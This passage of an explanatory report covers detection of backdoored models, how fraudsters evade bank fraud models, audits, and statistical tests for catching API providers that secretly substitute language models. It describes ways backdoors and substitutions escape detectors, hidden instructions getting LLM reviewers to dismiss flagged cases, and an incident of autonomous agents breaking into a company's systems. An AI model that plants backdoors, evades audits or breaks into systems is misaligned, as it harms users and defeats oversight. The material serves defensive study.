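The teams used two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights, and works best on small models when clean ones are available for comparison. Trigger inversion searches for a pattern that would make the model give the attacker's chosen answer. It takes much more computation but was arguably more successful.

The report lists AUCs for trigger inversion in 17 rounds, ranging from 0.61 to 1.00. The best AUC in each round was at least 0.86, except in a round with models that classify network traffic, where it was 0.71. These figures somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the list covers rounds in which it performed acceptably.

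The median of the best results was an AUC of 0.93. If the scores of clean and tampered models followed bell curves of equal width, this would correspond to detecting about 67% of tampered models with a 5% false-alarm rate, or 41% with a 1% rate. That would be useful for deciding which models to inspect further, but not for certifying that a model is clean.

Several teams reached an AUC of 1.00 on language models. The Purdue-led team's method relies on these backdoors making the model produce a fixed sentence. Given the first word of that sentence, a tampered model tends to continue with the rest, even when the trigger is absent. The method tries every possible first word and looks for a continuation to which the model assigns unusually high probability. A backdoor that changed the model's tone or judgement, without a fixed sentence, would not leave this trace. Reese and colleagues warn that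 subtler triggers, such as abstract concepts, make traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models.

The competition also let the defenders move last. Teams received sample models for each round and could submit a new detector about every 12 hours. For a round on Android malware, the organisers looked for poisoning methods that existing detectors handled badly. The best existing detector had an AUC of 0.87 overall and 0.62 against the hardest method, but one team later reached 0.99. A real attacker could reverse the order by testing a backdoor against published detectors before releasing the model. The attacker might also use one of the backdoor constructions that are provably hard to find.

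Backdoors that work less reliably may also be harder to detect. The organisers had left 12 tampered language models out of the competition because their backdoors worked less than 95% of the time. Four detectors with perfect scores in the competition gave very mixed results on these models, and the worst did little better than guessing. Twelve models are too few for a precise estimate, and in an earlier round on question answering, weaker backdoors typically reduced the AUC by less than 0.05. Even so, an attacker who can try a trigger many times may not need it to work reliably.

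### Honest models that look tampered

In most of the first 12 rounds, at least half of the teams misjudged between 4% and 14% of the clean models as tampered. When different detectors make the same mistake, the model is more likely to be the cause than any one detector.

Reese and colleagues suggest that these models may have natural weaknesses that resemble backdoors. A model can learn a false shortcut from honest data, such as associating cows with grass. A model that sorts satellite images might learn that a football pitch means a school. An army could then build a pitch on its base to mislead the model, and the pitch would work much like a planted trigger.

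If this explanation is right, natural weaknesses cause false alarms and also help attackers hide backdoors. A defender who finds a pattern that reliably fools a model can't tell from the pattern alone whether someone planted it. A detector that ignores weaknesses common in models without backdoors would also ignore a backdoor designed to look like such a weakness.

The evidence for the explanation is indirect. In a round on product reviews, teams commonly misjudged 36 of 252 clean models. Half of those 36 were trained on the same set of grocery reviews, one of 11 sets in use. Those reviews might create natural weaknesses, or they might be unlike the data the detectors had seen. In several rounds, though not all, the misjudged models also tended to have had stronger adversarial training. A bank that uses this defence against evasion might therefore make its model look more suspicious to a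 backdoor detector.

The organisers also searched directly for natural weaknesses in models that recognise traffic signs, by designing small patches to fool them. No patch similar in size and position to the planted triggers worked more than 80% of the time, except those that reproduced a planted trigger. The planted triggers themselves almost always worked. Reese and colleagues found no sign that natural weaknesses had distorted the competition's results.

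That test was poorly suited to answering the question, because most teams had misjudged only one of the 108 clean models in the traffic-sign round. The product-review round, which had 36 such models, would have been more informative, but the patches were designed for images. An attacker might also settle for a natural weakness that works much less than 80% of the time, which would leave no tampering for a detector to find.

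## Rare fraud, limited investigators and missing labels

A detector that works well in tests can still be of little use to a bank. If manipulation is rare, most of the detector's alarms will be false, and someone has to check them.

Suppose a bank handles 1,000,000 payments in a day and an attacker has manipulated 100 of them. The bank's detector flags 90% of manipulated payments and 1% of genuine ones. It therefore raises 90 correct alarms and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is correct. If each check took ten minutes, about 210 investigators would need a full eight-hour day to check every alarm.

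Raising the detection rate to 100% would give the bank only ten more true alarms and leave all the false ones. For half of the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%. The small decision tree in the Fraud Detection Handbook did much better, with 26 frauds among 100 alerts, mainly because fraud was nearly 60 times as common in that example.

### How staffing sets the threshold

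A bank with fewer investigators has to raise the threshold. The table shows the effect on the same detector, assuming the scores of genuine and manipulated payments follow bell curves of equal width.

| Alerts the team can check in a day | Manipulated payments among them | Genuine payments among them | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,089 | 90 | 9,999 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 69 | 931 | 69% |
| 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |

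With 100 checks a day, the bank misses 60 of the 100 manipulated payments, though its detector could have flagged 50 of those 60. A payment that narrowly missed the list would have about a 14% chance of being manipulated, and nobody would look at it. The staffing budget sets this tolerance. An attacker only needs to make a payment look less suspicious than the 100 that investigators check that day, even if it still looks abnormal.

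Ordinary frauds take up places on the same list. If 500 crude ones filled half of a list of 1,000, the team would catch 61% of manipulated payments instead of 69%.

It is hard to say how close real teams come to these figures. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) suggests that organisations withhold operational details because adversaries could use them. This precaution is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking how many alerts a typical bank raises or what share of them are false.

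### Labels that arrive late

When a fraud gets through, the bank usually finds out from a chargeback, in which the cardholder disputes the payment and gets the money back. Payment companies commonly wait 120 days or more before they judge a fraud model's performance, according to Solozobov. A bank with 70,000 payments a day would process 8.4 million in 120 days. If an attacker got ten frauds a day past the model, 1,200 would get through before the first day's labels counted as final.

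Some disputes arrive much sooner, but recent months always appear to have had less fraud than they did. Suppose a bank normally has 100 undetected frauds a month and hears about 60 of them within 30 days. If an attack raises the total to 150, the bank will have heard about 90 after 30 days. It could miss the attack if it compared the 90 with the final count of 100 for a normal month. It can avoid this by comparing the 90 with the 60 it normally hears about in 30 days. This comparison works only if cardholders take as long to report the new frauds as the old ones, and an attacker might pick victims who rarely read their statements.

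Some monitoring tools use the model's own probabilities in place of missing labels. If the model gives each of 1,000 approved payments a 1% chance of being fraudulent, the tool estimates that ten are, even if 50 disguised frauds are among them. Solozobov describes this weakness in a widely used method from the company NannyML. The method relies on the model's probabilities being accurate and typically overestimates performance once fraud patterns have changed.

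A bank that spots a problem can't always act on it quickly. Regulated institutions check software carefully before they release it, so a corrected model may take months to get through review while the old one keeps approving payments.

### Labels that never arrive

Some payments never get a reliable label. If a bank blocks a payment, no money moves and no cardholder complains, so the bank can't learn from the outcome whether the payment was fraudulent. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), a study of bias in fraud models, describes the same problem with blocked account openings and reports that companies commonly treat them as confirmed fraud when training the next model.

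A false alarm then becomes a fraud label, and the next model learns to repeat the mistake. The study simulated this process and found that the gap between customer groups' false-alarm rates tended to widen as wrong labels built up, even after the researchers had adjusted the model to make it fairer. For a bank with few investigators, repeated false alarms also take up places on the alert list.

The study assumes that it eventually becomes clear whether an approved case was fraudulent. That may be reasonable for a fraudulent account, which leaves unpaid debts. It is less safe for card payments, because a cardholder can overlook a small charge. Nobody has a reason to complain about the fake purchases on Taobao, because the buyer and the seller are working together.

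A bank can try to infer the missing labels from similar payments. *SR-Fraud* (2026) describes a language-model agent that revises a bank's fraud rules, and tests it on past payments using either inferred or true labels for the blocked ones. With inferred labels, the agent's rules raised the share of fraud caught by 12.3 percentage points over a fixed model, compared with 15.0 points with true labels. Both sets of labels led the agent to release the same group of blocked payments, so the inference worked fairly well for choosing a policy. According to the paper, this agreement doesn't show whether any individual blocked payment was fraudulent.

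Bad labels can also make a model look much better than it is. *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on simulated company data, includes a task of finding couriers who steal orders. The company had warned 659 couriers in the first half of the year and deactivated 203 of them, of whom 199 were thieves. But 254 of the 456 it had never deactivated were also thieves.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra trained several models on this history. It counted a courier as a thief if the company had deactivated the courier or confirmed a theft. Its predictions reached an AUC of 0.932 on later data, but that figure measures agreement with the company's labels, which missed many of the thieves. The instructions had recommended these labels, so the mistake was only partly Astra's, and it warned in its final note that they were not independent proof of intent. The evidence needed to separate thieves from unlucky couriers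 was elsewhere in the company's data.

### When evasion becomes training data

Retraining on incomplete labels can make a successful evasion last. Suppose a bank flags payments with an estimated fraud probability above 3%. A gang finds a type of payment that the model scores too low, and soon 50 of every 1,000 payments of that type are fraudulent. Cardholders report 20 of the 50. The bank's records then show a fraud rate of 2% instead of the true 5%. A model that learns perfectly from those records will estimate 2%, which is below the threshold, so the bank will keep approving the payments.

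With complete labels, the retrained model would have flagged the fraudulent payments that cardholders didn't report. Because the model gives these payments low scores, investigators don't review them either, so the bank has to rely on the same cardholders for the next round of labels. Paladini and colleagues simulated attackers who also used transfers that had passed undetected as a base for larger ones.

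More data of the same kind wouldn't correct the error. The bank needs either an estimate of how much fraud goes unreported or some labels that depend on neither the model's scores nor the cardholders' complaints.

Insurers have a similar problem when they investigate only the most suspicious claims. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) warns that this practice can teach a model the wrong characteristics of fraud. If investigators never examine low-value, ordinary-looking claims, the model gets no evidence that such claims can be fraudulent.

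### Random audits

The most direct remedy is to investigate some approved payments at random, whatever their score, as some banks already do. Every approved payment is equally likely to be checked, so learning how to get a low score doesn't help an attacker avoid these audits.

If 0.2% of approved payments contain hidden fraud, a random check of 1,000 has an 86% chance of finding at least one case:

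1 − (1 − 0.002)^1000 ≈ 0.86

Finding one fraud would prove that the model misses some, but not that it misses more than before. The bank would need about 8,000 checks to distinguish a rate of 0.2% from a normal rate of 0.1%, with the usual 5% chance of a false alarm and 80% chance of detecting a real increase. It would expect to find 16 frauds at the higher rate and eight at the normal one.

Rarer fraud takes far more work to find:

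| Hidden fraud among approved payments | Chance that 1,000 checks find at least one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 86% | About 1,500 |
| 0.05% | 39% | About 6,000 |
| 0.006% | 6% | About 50,000 |

The last row matches the bank that checks 100 alerts a day and misses 60 manipulated payments in a million. Random audits would be a poor way to find those 60. Even if an audit of 1,000 payments found no fraud, the fraud rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 payments in a million.

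These calculations assume investigators recognise every fraud they check. If they recognised only half, the chance of finding at least one case at a fraud rate of 0.2% would fall from 86% to 63%. A phone call to the cardholder will usually expose a stolen card, but a buyer who took part in a fake purchase will say it was genuine.

*Consistency of Selection Strategies* proposes a compromise in which the chance of investigating a claim is proportional to its estimated probability of fraud. Suppose an insurer can investigate one of ten claims, and its model gives one claim a 30% probability of fraud and the others 2% each. The usual approach would always pick the first claim, while the proposed one would pick it about 63% of the time and each of the others about 4%. The insurer would still find a good deal of fraud and would also learn something about ordinary-looking claims.

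Selecting claims at random, with chances proportional to their estimated probability of fraud, is less useful against deliberate evasion. A fraudster who lowers a claim's estimated probability from 2% to 0.1% also makes an investigation about 20 times less likely. The insurer can correct its statistics by weighting unlikely picks more heavily, so that a claim with a 1-in-500 chance of selection counts as 500 claims. But the sample would usually contain no frauds among these unlikely picks, and a single one would change the estimate a great deal. An insurer worried about evasion should therefore reserve some investigations for a random sample that ignores the score.

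The paper also explains why these strategies are hard to compare on real data. A fair comparison would need claims that an insurer had chosen at random and investigated fully, and the usual approach doesn't produce them.

### What audits cost and who pays

In the earlier example with 100 checks a day, the bank could use ten for random audits. It would then leave the last ten alerts on its list unchecked, missing only one or two manipulated payments a day. But it would need 100 days to audit 1,000 payments and more than two years to audit 8,000. By then, an attacker could have stopped and the normal rate could have changed.

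A manager may also find the audits hard to defend. With hidden fraud at 0.2%, 1,000 random checks find about two frauds, while the 1,000 highest-scoring payments in the example contain 69 manipulated ones. If the bank judges its fraud team by frauds caught per hour, the team has a reason to drop the audits. This measure doesn't count the audits' value, which is to correct the model and the estimate of how much fraud it misses.

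Audits of approved payments can't show whether the bank was right to block the others. To find out, the bank has to release some payments it would normally block. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) calls such a control group a simple form of exploration, meaning decisions made partly to learn from the result. If a quarter of blocked payments are fraudulent and the average loss per fraud is 100 euros, releasing ten at random each day would cost about 250 euros a day. The bank would also approve seven or eight more genuine purchases a day.

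The paper also suggests cheaper experiments, such as releasing payments where the expected cost is low or the model is unsure. A bank could release 5-euro payments and keep blocking 2,000-euro ones, but it would then learn little from the labels about large payments, where a missed evasion costs the most.

The party that bears the loss may not be the one that benefits from the information. Depending on the dispute rules, a fraudulent payment can cost the bank or the merchant money, and the cardholder has the trouble of disputing it. A bank that can pass the loss to a merchant has less reason to pay for audits. It could also run a control group too freely, at the merchants' expense, unless it agreed to cover their losses.

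### Language models as extra investigators

If checking alerts took much less work, the bank could keep a lower threshold. Suppose a language model reviewed all 10,089 alerts from the first example, correctly dismissing 90% of the false ones and wrongly dismissing 10% of the true ones. Investigators would have 1,081 alerts left to check, including 81 manipulated payments. A stricter threshold alone, set to produce the same number of alerts, would catch about 70. This gain depends on the language model making different mistakes from the detector. If the same disguise worked on both, the second check would add little.

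Published research doesn't yet show whether such a system would pay for itself. Gabani reviewed 49 sources on language models in fraud work, content moderation and related security problems. Of the 18 about fraud and investigations, none clearly reported how long each decision took or what it cost in dollars, and none tested calibration, the match between stated risks and actual fraud rates. Without calibration, a bank can't tell how many frauds it will miss if it dismisses every case below a given risk.

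Tests against attackers were also usually missing. The *FAA Framework*, which Gabani considers one of the most detailed examples, was tried on 500 investigations, but its published evaluation includes no attacks. Such tests matter because an investigator's file can contain text that a fraudster wrote. In a large public competition that Gabani cites, hidden instructions worked on all 13 leading models tested, in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts. At 8.5%, hidden instructions would get about eight of the example's 90 flagged payments dismissed, slightly fewer than the nine the model already dismisses by mistake. A fraudster who could keep trying would succeed more often, and the competition's rates may not apply to fraud files.

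The review is limited because one person did all the coding and it covers little traditional bank fraud. Gabani searched specifically for production systems in content moderation but made no equivalent search for the speed and cost of fraud systems, so the search may explain part of the difference between the two fields. A later check, in July 2026, found newer papers that reported calibration or set a time limit for each decision, including one on payment disputes. Gabani cautiously recommends using conventional models for routine decisions and language models to help with difficult cases and investigations.

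### What the rules require

US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on models in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. An American Banker opinion article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, lists fraud detection among the uses the guidance covers. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so it doesn't cover a language model that reviews alerts. It also excludes simple rule-based software, which seems to include hand-written blocking rules.

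The guidance isn't binding. Supervisors won't criticize a bank just for ignoring it, but they can still act against unlawful or unsafe practices. It recommends that banks validate a model before using it, compare its outputs with real outcomes and monitor it as products, customers and markets change. For a fraud model, those outcomes come from the same late and incomplete labels. The guidance also recommends that independent experts challenge the model. They could choose to attack it, but the sections on validation and monitoring don't recommend tests against deliberate manipulation.

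The EU's AI Act addresses such attacks in its rules for "high-risk" systems, as set out on the European Commission's *Article 15* page. These systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and resist attempts to alter their outputs. Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent and detect poisoning and evasion. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. This requirement could cover a fraud model that learns from the payments it blocks.

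Most banks' fraud models are exempt from the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. The Act's *Annex III* classifies credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud. According to Mondaq's *High Risk AI in Financial Services*, a legal commentary, the exception applies when fraud detection is the system's main purpose. The exception does not cover public authorities' checks on benefit claims. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) treat a system that flags possible fraud in those claims as high-risk, even if a person makes the final decision, because a flag can delay or stop someone's payments. The Act therefore requires a benefits office to protect its model against evasion but does not require this of a bank with a similar model.

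Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the duties also do not apply to the systems listed in Annex III until 2 December 2027. Systems in use before then are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

Even then, Article 15 will not specify a test, a minimum detection rate or how much knowledge to assume the attacker has. A developer could try a few fixed attacks and report good results. Many defences that later failed against adaptive attackers had passed tests like this. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in these provisions and note that they have received little attention. Article 15 also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement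 methods, which could eventually make the duty more precise.

So neither the US guidance nor the AI Act's high-risk rules require a bank to test an ordinary fraud model against deliberate manipulation, though general security rules may apply to the computers it runs on. In April 2026 the OCC said the three US agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Such a request imposes no new rules, as The Financial Express' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* points out, but it helps the agencies decide whether to write any.

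## Detecting tampered or substituted model outputs

A bank that rents a language model to review fraud alerts has to trust the provider that runs it. The provider could bill for one model and answer some requests with a cheaper one. The bank sees only the text, and a single answer from the cheaper model can look normal. Substituting only a small share of answers saves the provider less money but leaves less evidence.

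Substitution is harder to detect because honest providers' answers also differ from one another when they run the same model with different settings, software and hardware. If the developer has published the model's weights, an auditor can run a trusted copy and test whether a batch of answers is consistent with that copy's outputs. With more information from the provider, the auditor can work out almost exactly what an honest answer would have been.

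### Comparing two sets of answers

In 2025 Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin introduced Model Equality Testing. The auditor sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy, then compares the two sets of answers using maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), the measure that Grosse and colleagues applied to manipulated images. One version counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position. If *S* is the average share of matching positions for two answers to the same prompt, then

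MMD² = *S*(provider, provider) + *S*(copy, copy) − 2*S*(provider, copy)

Suppose two answers match at 40% of positions on average when both come from the provider or both from the copy, but at only 34% when one comes from each. MMD² is then 0.40 + 0.40 − 2 × 0.34 = 0.12. MMD² would be close to zero if the provider ran the same model as the copy, with the same settings.

Partial substitution is much harder to detect this way. As with partly manipulated batches of images, detecting substitution of 10% of the answers takes roughly 100 times as many answers as detecting complete substitution.

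A dishonest provider could also recognise unusual test prompts and send them to the real model, as Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*. Their own test uses ordinary prompts and needs only one answer from the provider to each.

### Ranking each answer

For every prompt, the Rank-Based Uniformity Test also generates many answers, typically 100, from the trusted copy. The copy scores these answers and the one being tested. At each position in an answer, it ranks every possible token from most to least likely and records the rank of the token used. The answer's score is the average logarithm of these ranks, so an answer full of unlikely tokens gets a high score. Zhu and colleagues compared this score with four alternatives and found that it distinguished models best.

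The provider's answer then gets a percentile among the copy's answers:

*r* = (number of lower scores + *U* × number of equal scores) / 100

*U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. An answer that scores higher than 73 of the copy's 100 answers and ties with none has a percentile of 0.73. If the provider runs the same model with the same settings, all percentiles are equally likely. If the provider substitutes a cheaper model that often picks words to which the advertised model assigns low probability, too many percentiles will be near 1.

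The auditor sorts the percentiles from *n* prompts and measures how unevenly they are spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

ω² = 1/(12*n*) + Σᵢ [(2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*₍ᵢ₎]²

An alarm goes off if an honest provider would produce such a large value less than 5% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues' test detected substitution more often than MMD did with the same number of requests in every scenario they tried, including compressed models, hidden instructions and a completely different model. However, they gave the provider's model and the copy the same settings. A real provider might use a higher temperature without telling anyone, which would make its percentiles uneven even if it had substituted nothing.

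### Looking for a few very unusual answers

*API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test that allows for such differences. Its composite null hypothesis, that the provider is honest, covers 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, depending on the model and the length of the answers. These include several temperatures, limits on unlikely tokens, penalties for repeating words, a default system prompt (standing instructions that the provider adds to each request) and compressed weights.

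The test relies on the fact that a changed setting tends to make all the answers slightly more or less probable under the advertised model, while partial substitution leaves most answers unchanged and makes a few very improbable.

The auditor first uses the trusted copy to score each answer. The surprisal of a token is *s* = −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability that the copy gave it. At each position, the copy's probabilities also determine the expected surprisal *H* and its variance σ². The answer's score adds these up over all its tokens:

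*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √(Σσ²)

Suppose an answer has 30 tokens, and at each position the copy gives one token a 90% probability and another 10%. A typical answer would have the less likely token at three positions and a *z* of 0. An answer that had it at eight positions would have a *z* of about 3.04.

The auditor then finds the temperature that brings the sum of the batch's scores closest to zero. This removes most of the effect of a provider's unusual temperature and some of the effect of other settings. Finally, the auditor counts the answers that still have a *z* above 3.

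To set the alarm threshold, the auditor runs the trusted copy in every legitimate configuration and simulates many honest batches. For each configuration, the auditor finds the count that only 5% of honest batches exceed. The highest of these counts becomes the threshold.

### What 200 requests can reveal

Mei and colleagues tested 26 honest endpoints, each being one provider's service for one model. Seventeen offered Qwen3.8-27B and nine offered Gemma-4-31B-it. To simulate substitution, they replaced a random share of answers from their own copies of the models with real answers from other models. The table shows the results for 10% substitution. Detection and false-alarm rates are per batch of requests, not per answer.

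| Advertised model and longest answer | Alarm threshold (200 requests) | Highest false-alarm rate (200 requests) | Detection rate (200 requests) | Detection rate (400 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 30 tokens | More than 7 unusual answers | 3.5% | 33% | 62% |
| Qwen, 400 tokens | More than 5 | 0.2% | 69% | 93% |
| Gemma, 30 tokens | More than 8 | 0.3% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma, 400 tokens | More than 5 | 6.9% | 100% | 100% |

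The substitute for Qwen was the previous release, Qwen3.6-27B, served by an outside provider. The substitute for Gemma was a related model that uses only part of its weights for each token. An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in provider charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU.

The thresholds help explain the weaker results. With 10% substitution, about 20 of 200 answers come from the cheaper model. For short Qwen answers, the alarm is triggered by eight or more unusual answers, so roughly 40% of the substituted answers must be unusual unless some honest answers are too. With 5% substitution, only about ten answers are substituted, and the detection rate falls from 33% to 9%.

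The substitutes that would save the most computing were usually easier to detect. Qwen3.6-27B should save little, because it has the same number of parameters as the model it replaced. When 10% of the Qwen answers were replaced with answers from a smaller or partly active Qwen model, the detection rate was between 73% and 100%. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from a different developer, was detectable in almost every batch.

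When the substitute was Qwen3.6-27B running on its developer's own platform and giving long answers, API-TAIL never detected 10% substitution and detected 25% substitution 7% of the time, whether it used 200 or 400 requests. At 25% substitution, about 50 of every 200 answers came from the substitute, yet in 93% of batches no more than five answers counted as unusual. When the outside provider served the same model, API-TAIL detected it 98% of the time, so a detection rate for one version of a substitute may not apply to another.

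### The price of a wider honest range

If *q*₉₅(*c*) is the count that 5% of honest batches exceed in configuration *c*, the threshold is

τ = max over *c* of *q*₉₅(*c*)

Adding a legitimate configuration can raise this maximum but not lower it. If the scores of honest answers followed a standard bell curve, only 0.13% would exceed 3, and a batch of 200 would rarely contain more than one. The thresholds of five to eight therefore seem to allow mostly for differences in settings rather than for chance.

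A small increase in the threshold can greatly reduce the detection rate. When Mei and colleagues fitted the temperature by a more standard method, the fitted temperatures were almost the same, but some honest configurations produced more unusual answers. The threshold for short Qwen answers rose from seven to nine, and the detection rate for 10% substitution fell from 33% to 11%. For long answers, the threshold rose from five to ten and the detection rate fell from 69% to 6%.

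Calibrating on all the legitimate configurations weakened the older tests even more. With 200 requests and 10% substitution, adapted versions of Model Equality Testing and the Rank-Based Uniformity Test then had a detection rate of zero. The team made this comparison only for short answers. A version of Model Equality Testing closer to the original, with ten answers per prompt from each side, also detected nothing, even with 25% substitution.

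Both older tests react to changes that slightly affect every answer, such as a different temperature. To avoid accusing honest providers, the auditor has to set the threshold above the effect of the largest such change, and a 10% substitution may not reach it. API-TAIL has the same problem without its temperature adjustment. With the temperature fixed at 1, its detection rate fell to zero in three of the four settings. The older tests can still work well when the auditor knows the provider's exact settings.

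Narrowing the range of legitimate configurations can increase false alarms. When Mei and colleagues removed the repetition penalties from these configurations, the false-alarm rate for the Qwen developer's own service rose from 3.5% to 26.9% on short answers. The team had found in earlier work that this service discourages the model from reusing words.

An alarm also doesn't establish that the provider substituted anything. One Qwen provider openly added its own system prompt, and API-TAIL flagged 79% of its batches of short answers and 99% of its batches of long ones. The team counted some compressed versions of the advertised model as legitimate, though a customer who paid for full precision might disagree. Providers that compressed the weights to four bits mostly passed the test on short answers.

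The study didn't test a provider that knew about API-TAIL and adapted to it. Such a provider has the advertised model too, so it could check whether the cheaper model's answers look unusual before sending them. The checks would reduce its savings.

The study comes from TokenRhythm Technologies, an AI infrastructure start-up. Two of its contributors, Wang Yunhe and Han Kai, are the company's chief executive and chief technology officer, and both previously worked at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, according to Sina Finance's *王云鹤创业估值数亿美元，押注多模型Harness和Agent* (2026). An AI infrastructure company could have an interest in which providers customers trust. But the paper identifies the endpoints only by codes, and the team fixed the thresholds and comparisons before scoring any of the providers' answers.

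### When the auditor has no copy

Many commercial models have secret weights, so an outside auditor can't run a copy. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much of each an auditor needs in this position.

One experiment used 1,500 small classifiers trained on synthetic data with five input features. When queried, a dishonest developer reported the classifier's response to a different input. The developer chose the closest input with the opposite prediction and similar confidence, so the false response looked plausible. The auditor trained a neural network on other classifiers to recognise these mismatches.

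When the auditor saw only the predictions, the AUC stayed at about 0.50, no better than chance. More queries and a larger network didn't help. A prediction of "yes" can be correct for one input and wrong for another, and the word doesn't show which input produced it.

Access to the classifier's raw score raised the AUC by an average of 0.08. The last hidden layer, the layer of internal calculations closest to the output, added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the first hidden layer added 0.05, perhaps because it preserves information about the input that later layers lose. With all of these, the average AUC was only about 0.69. Results improved with more queries, up to about 100 per classifier, but a larger network rarely helped.

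This problem is harder than the one API-TAIL addresses because the auditor has no trusted copy to compare against. Someone with a copy of one of these small classifiers could rerun the query and see that the prediction was wrong.

Goyal and colleagues also tried to detect lies in the answers of four large language models. Detectors that used only text and word probabilities reached an average AUC of 0.90 with 3,000 example conversations. Detectors with access to one hidden layer reached 0.92 with only 100. But even detectors with full access and the most data, which averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, fell to 0.67 on other kinds.

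Outside investigators may get little access even after a serious incident. The paper describes an investigation after autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

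### Replaying the random choices

An auditor who has the model's weights and some help from the provider can often have a much narrower range of outputs to accept as honest. For example, if the provider shares the seed behind a language model's random choices, the auditor can generate the same random numbers and work out which words an honest provider would have chosen.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, turned this idea into a test called Token-DiFR. Many serving programs choose a token by adding a random number to the model's score for every possible token and taking the highest total. If ℓ is a token's score, *g* its random number and *T* the temperature, the total is

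ℓ + *Tg*

The auditor feeds the prompt and the provider's answer into a trusted copy of the model, which calculates the totals at every position. The gap at each position is the highest total minus the total for the provider's token. If the highest total is 12.30 and the provider's token has 12.28, rounding could explain the gap, but a total of 9.80 would be suspicious. The auditor caps very large gaps, averages them over many tokens and compares the result with the average from honest runs.

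More than 98% of the tokens from an honest provider match the auditor's choices exactly. A test that uses only the text must allow for every plausible answer, whereas Token-DiFR usually allows for one token at each position and occasionally two or three.

The table shows the AUC for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models Karvonen and colleagues tested. Each batch came entirely from the changed version.

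| Change | 300 tokens | 3,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong seed | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weights compressed to 4 bits | 0.9993 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stored intermediate results compressed to 8 bits | 0.92 | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.77 |

The result for 4-bit compression is slightly weaker if the auditor can't tolerate many false alarms. For thresholds with a false-alarm rate below 1%, the AUC is 0.977 at 300 tokens and 1.00 at 1,000 tokens.

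Many ordinary answers are about 300 tokens long, so an auditor could often test for this kind of compression one answer at a time. If a provider compressed the model for only 10% of requests, the other 90% would then do little to hide this. Detecting smaller changes takes several answers, and mixing in answers from the original model would weaken the evidence.

Token-DiFR also withstood a simple attempt to hide compression. Karvonen and colleagues adjusted the temperature of compressed models until their text was, on average, as surprising as text from the uncompressed models. A detector based on average surprisal then did little better than guessing, but Token-DiFR remained accurate. It should also be able to detect the biased word sampling that Yao and colleagues tested on financial advice, because a biased choice would often differ from the one the seed determines.

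### Why different hardware weakens the replay

If the provider and the auditor use different GPUs, their calculations round differently, and some tokens don't match even when the provider is honest. The auditor has to accept these differences, which can be as large as those caused by a real change to the model.

On Nvidia's H200 GPUs, the average gap for an honest run of Qwen3-30B-A3B was close to zero. On the older A100 it was 0.02, as large as on the H200 when the provider compressed stored intermediate results to 8 bits. When Karvonen and colleagues accepted both types of GPU, Token-DiFR needed more tokens to detect that compression and could not reliably detect the small temperature change. With matching hardware and software, it could detect both using a few thousand tokens.

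Software can matter even more. An honest run with a different serving program had an average gap of 0.06, compared with 0.05 for 4-bit compression. The team judged the 0.06 gap too large to tolerate and left the program out of the honest group for the main results. They argue that users must decide which differences to accept. A customer who accepted every honest program would have trouble detecting 4-bit compression.

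### What the provider has to share

Token-DiFR can be used only if the model's weights are published or the developer is testing its own service. For ordinary requests, the provider must also let the auditor set the seed and must explain how its software uses random numbers to choose words. Some providers may refuse, though the serving program vLLM already supports both.

At temperature zero, no seed is necessary. Karvonen and colleagues used this setting to test five public Llama 3.1 8B services with 2,000 prompts each. Groq's answers were close to those of the full-precision model, and Silicon Flow's were close to those of the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more, but two used an older chat template, which probably explains much of the difference.

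A dishonest provider could run the real model only when a customer asks for temperature zero, so the auditor needs the seed to check the requests that customers normally send.

The team also tested Activation-DiFR, in which the provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal calculations along with each answer. This method needs no seed and detected 4-bit compression from two tokens with an AUC of 0.9997. However, it checks only that the internal calculations match the text. A provider could write any text, run it through the correct model and send the resulting record, and the auditor would not know whether the model had generated the text.

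### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that common serving programs on Nvidia GPUs give identical results, including rounding, if the auditor recreates the original conditions. Cankaya, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, developed this verification method partly for international agreements on AI, where countries would have to check each other's claims.

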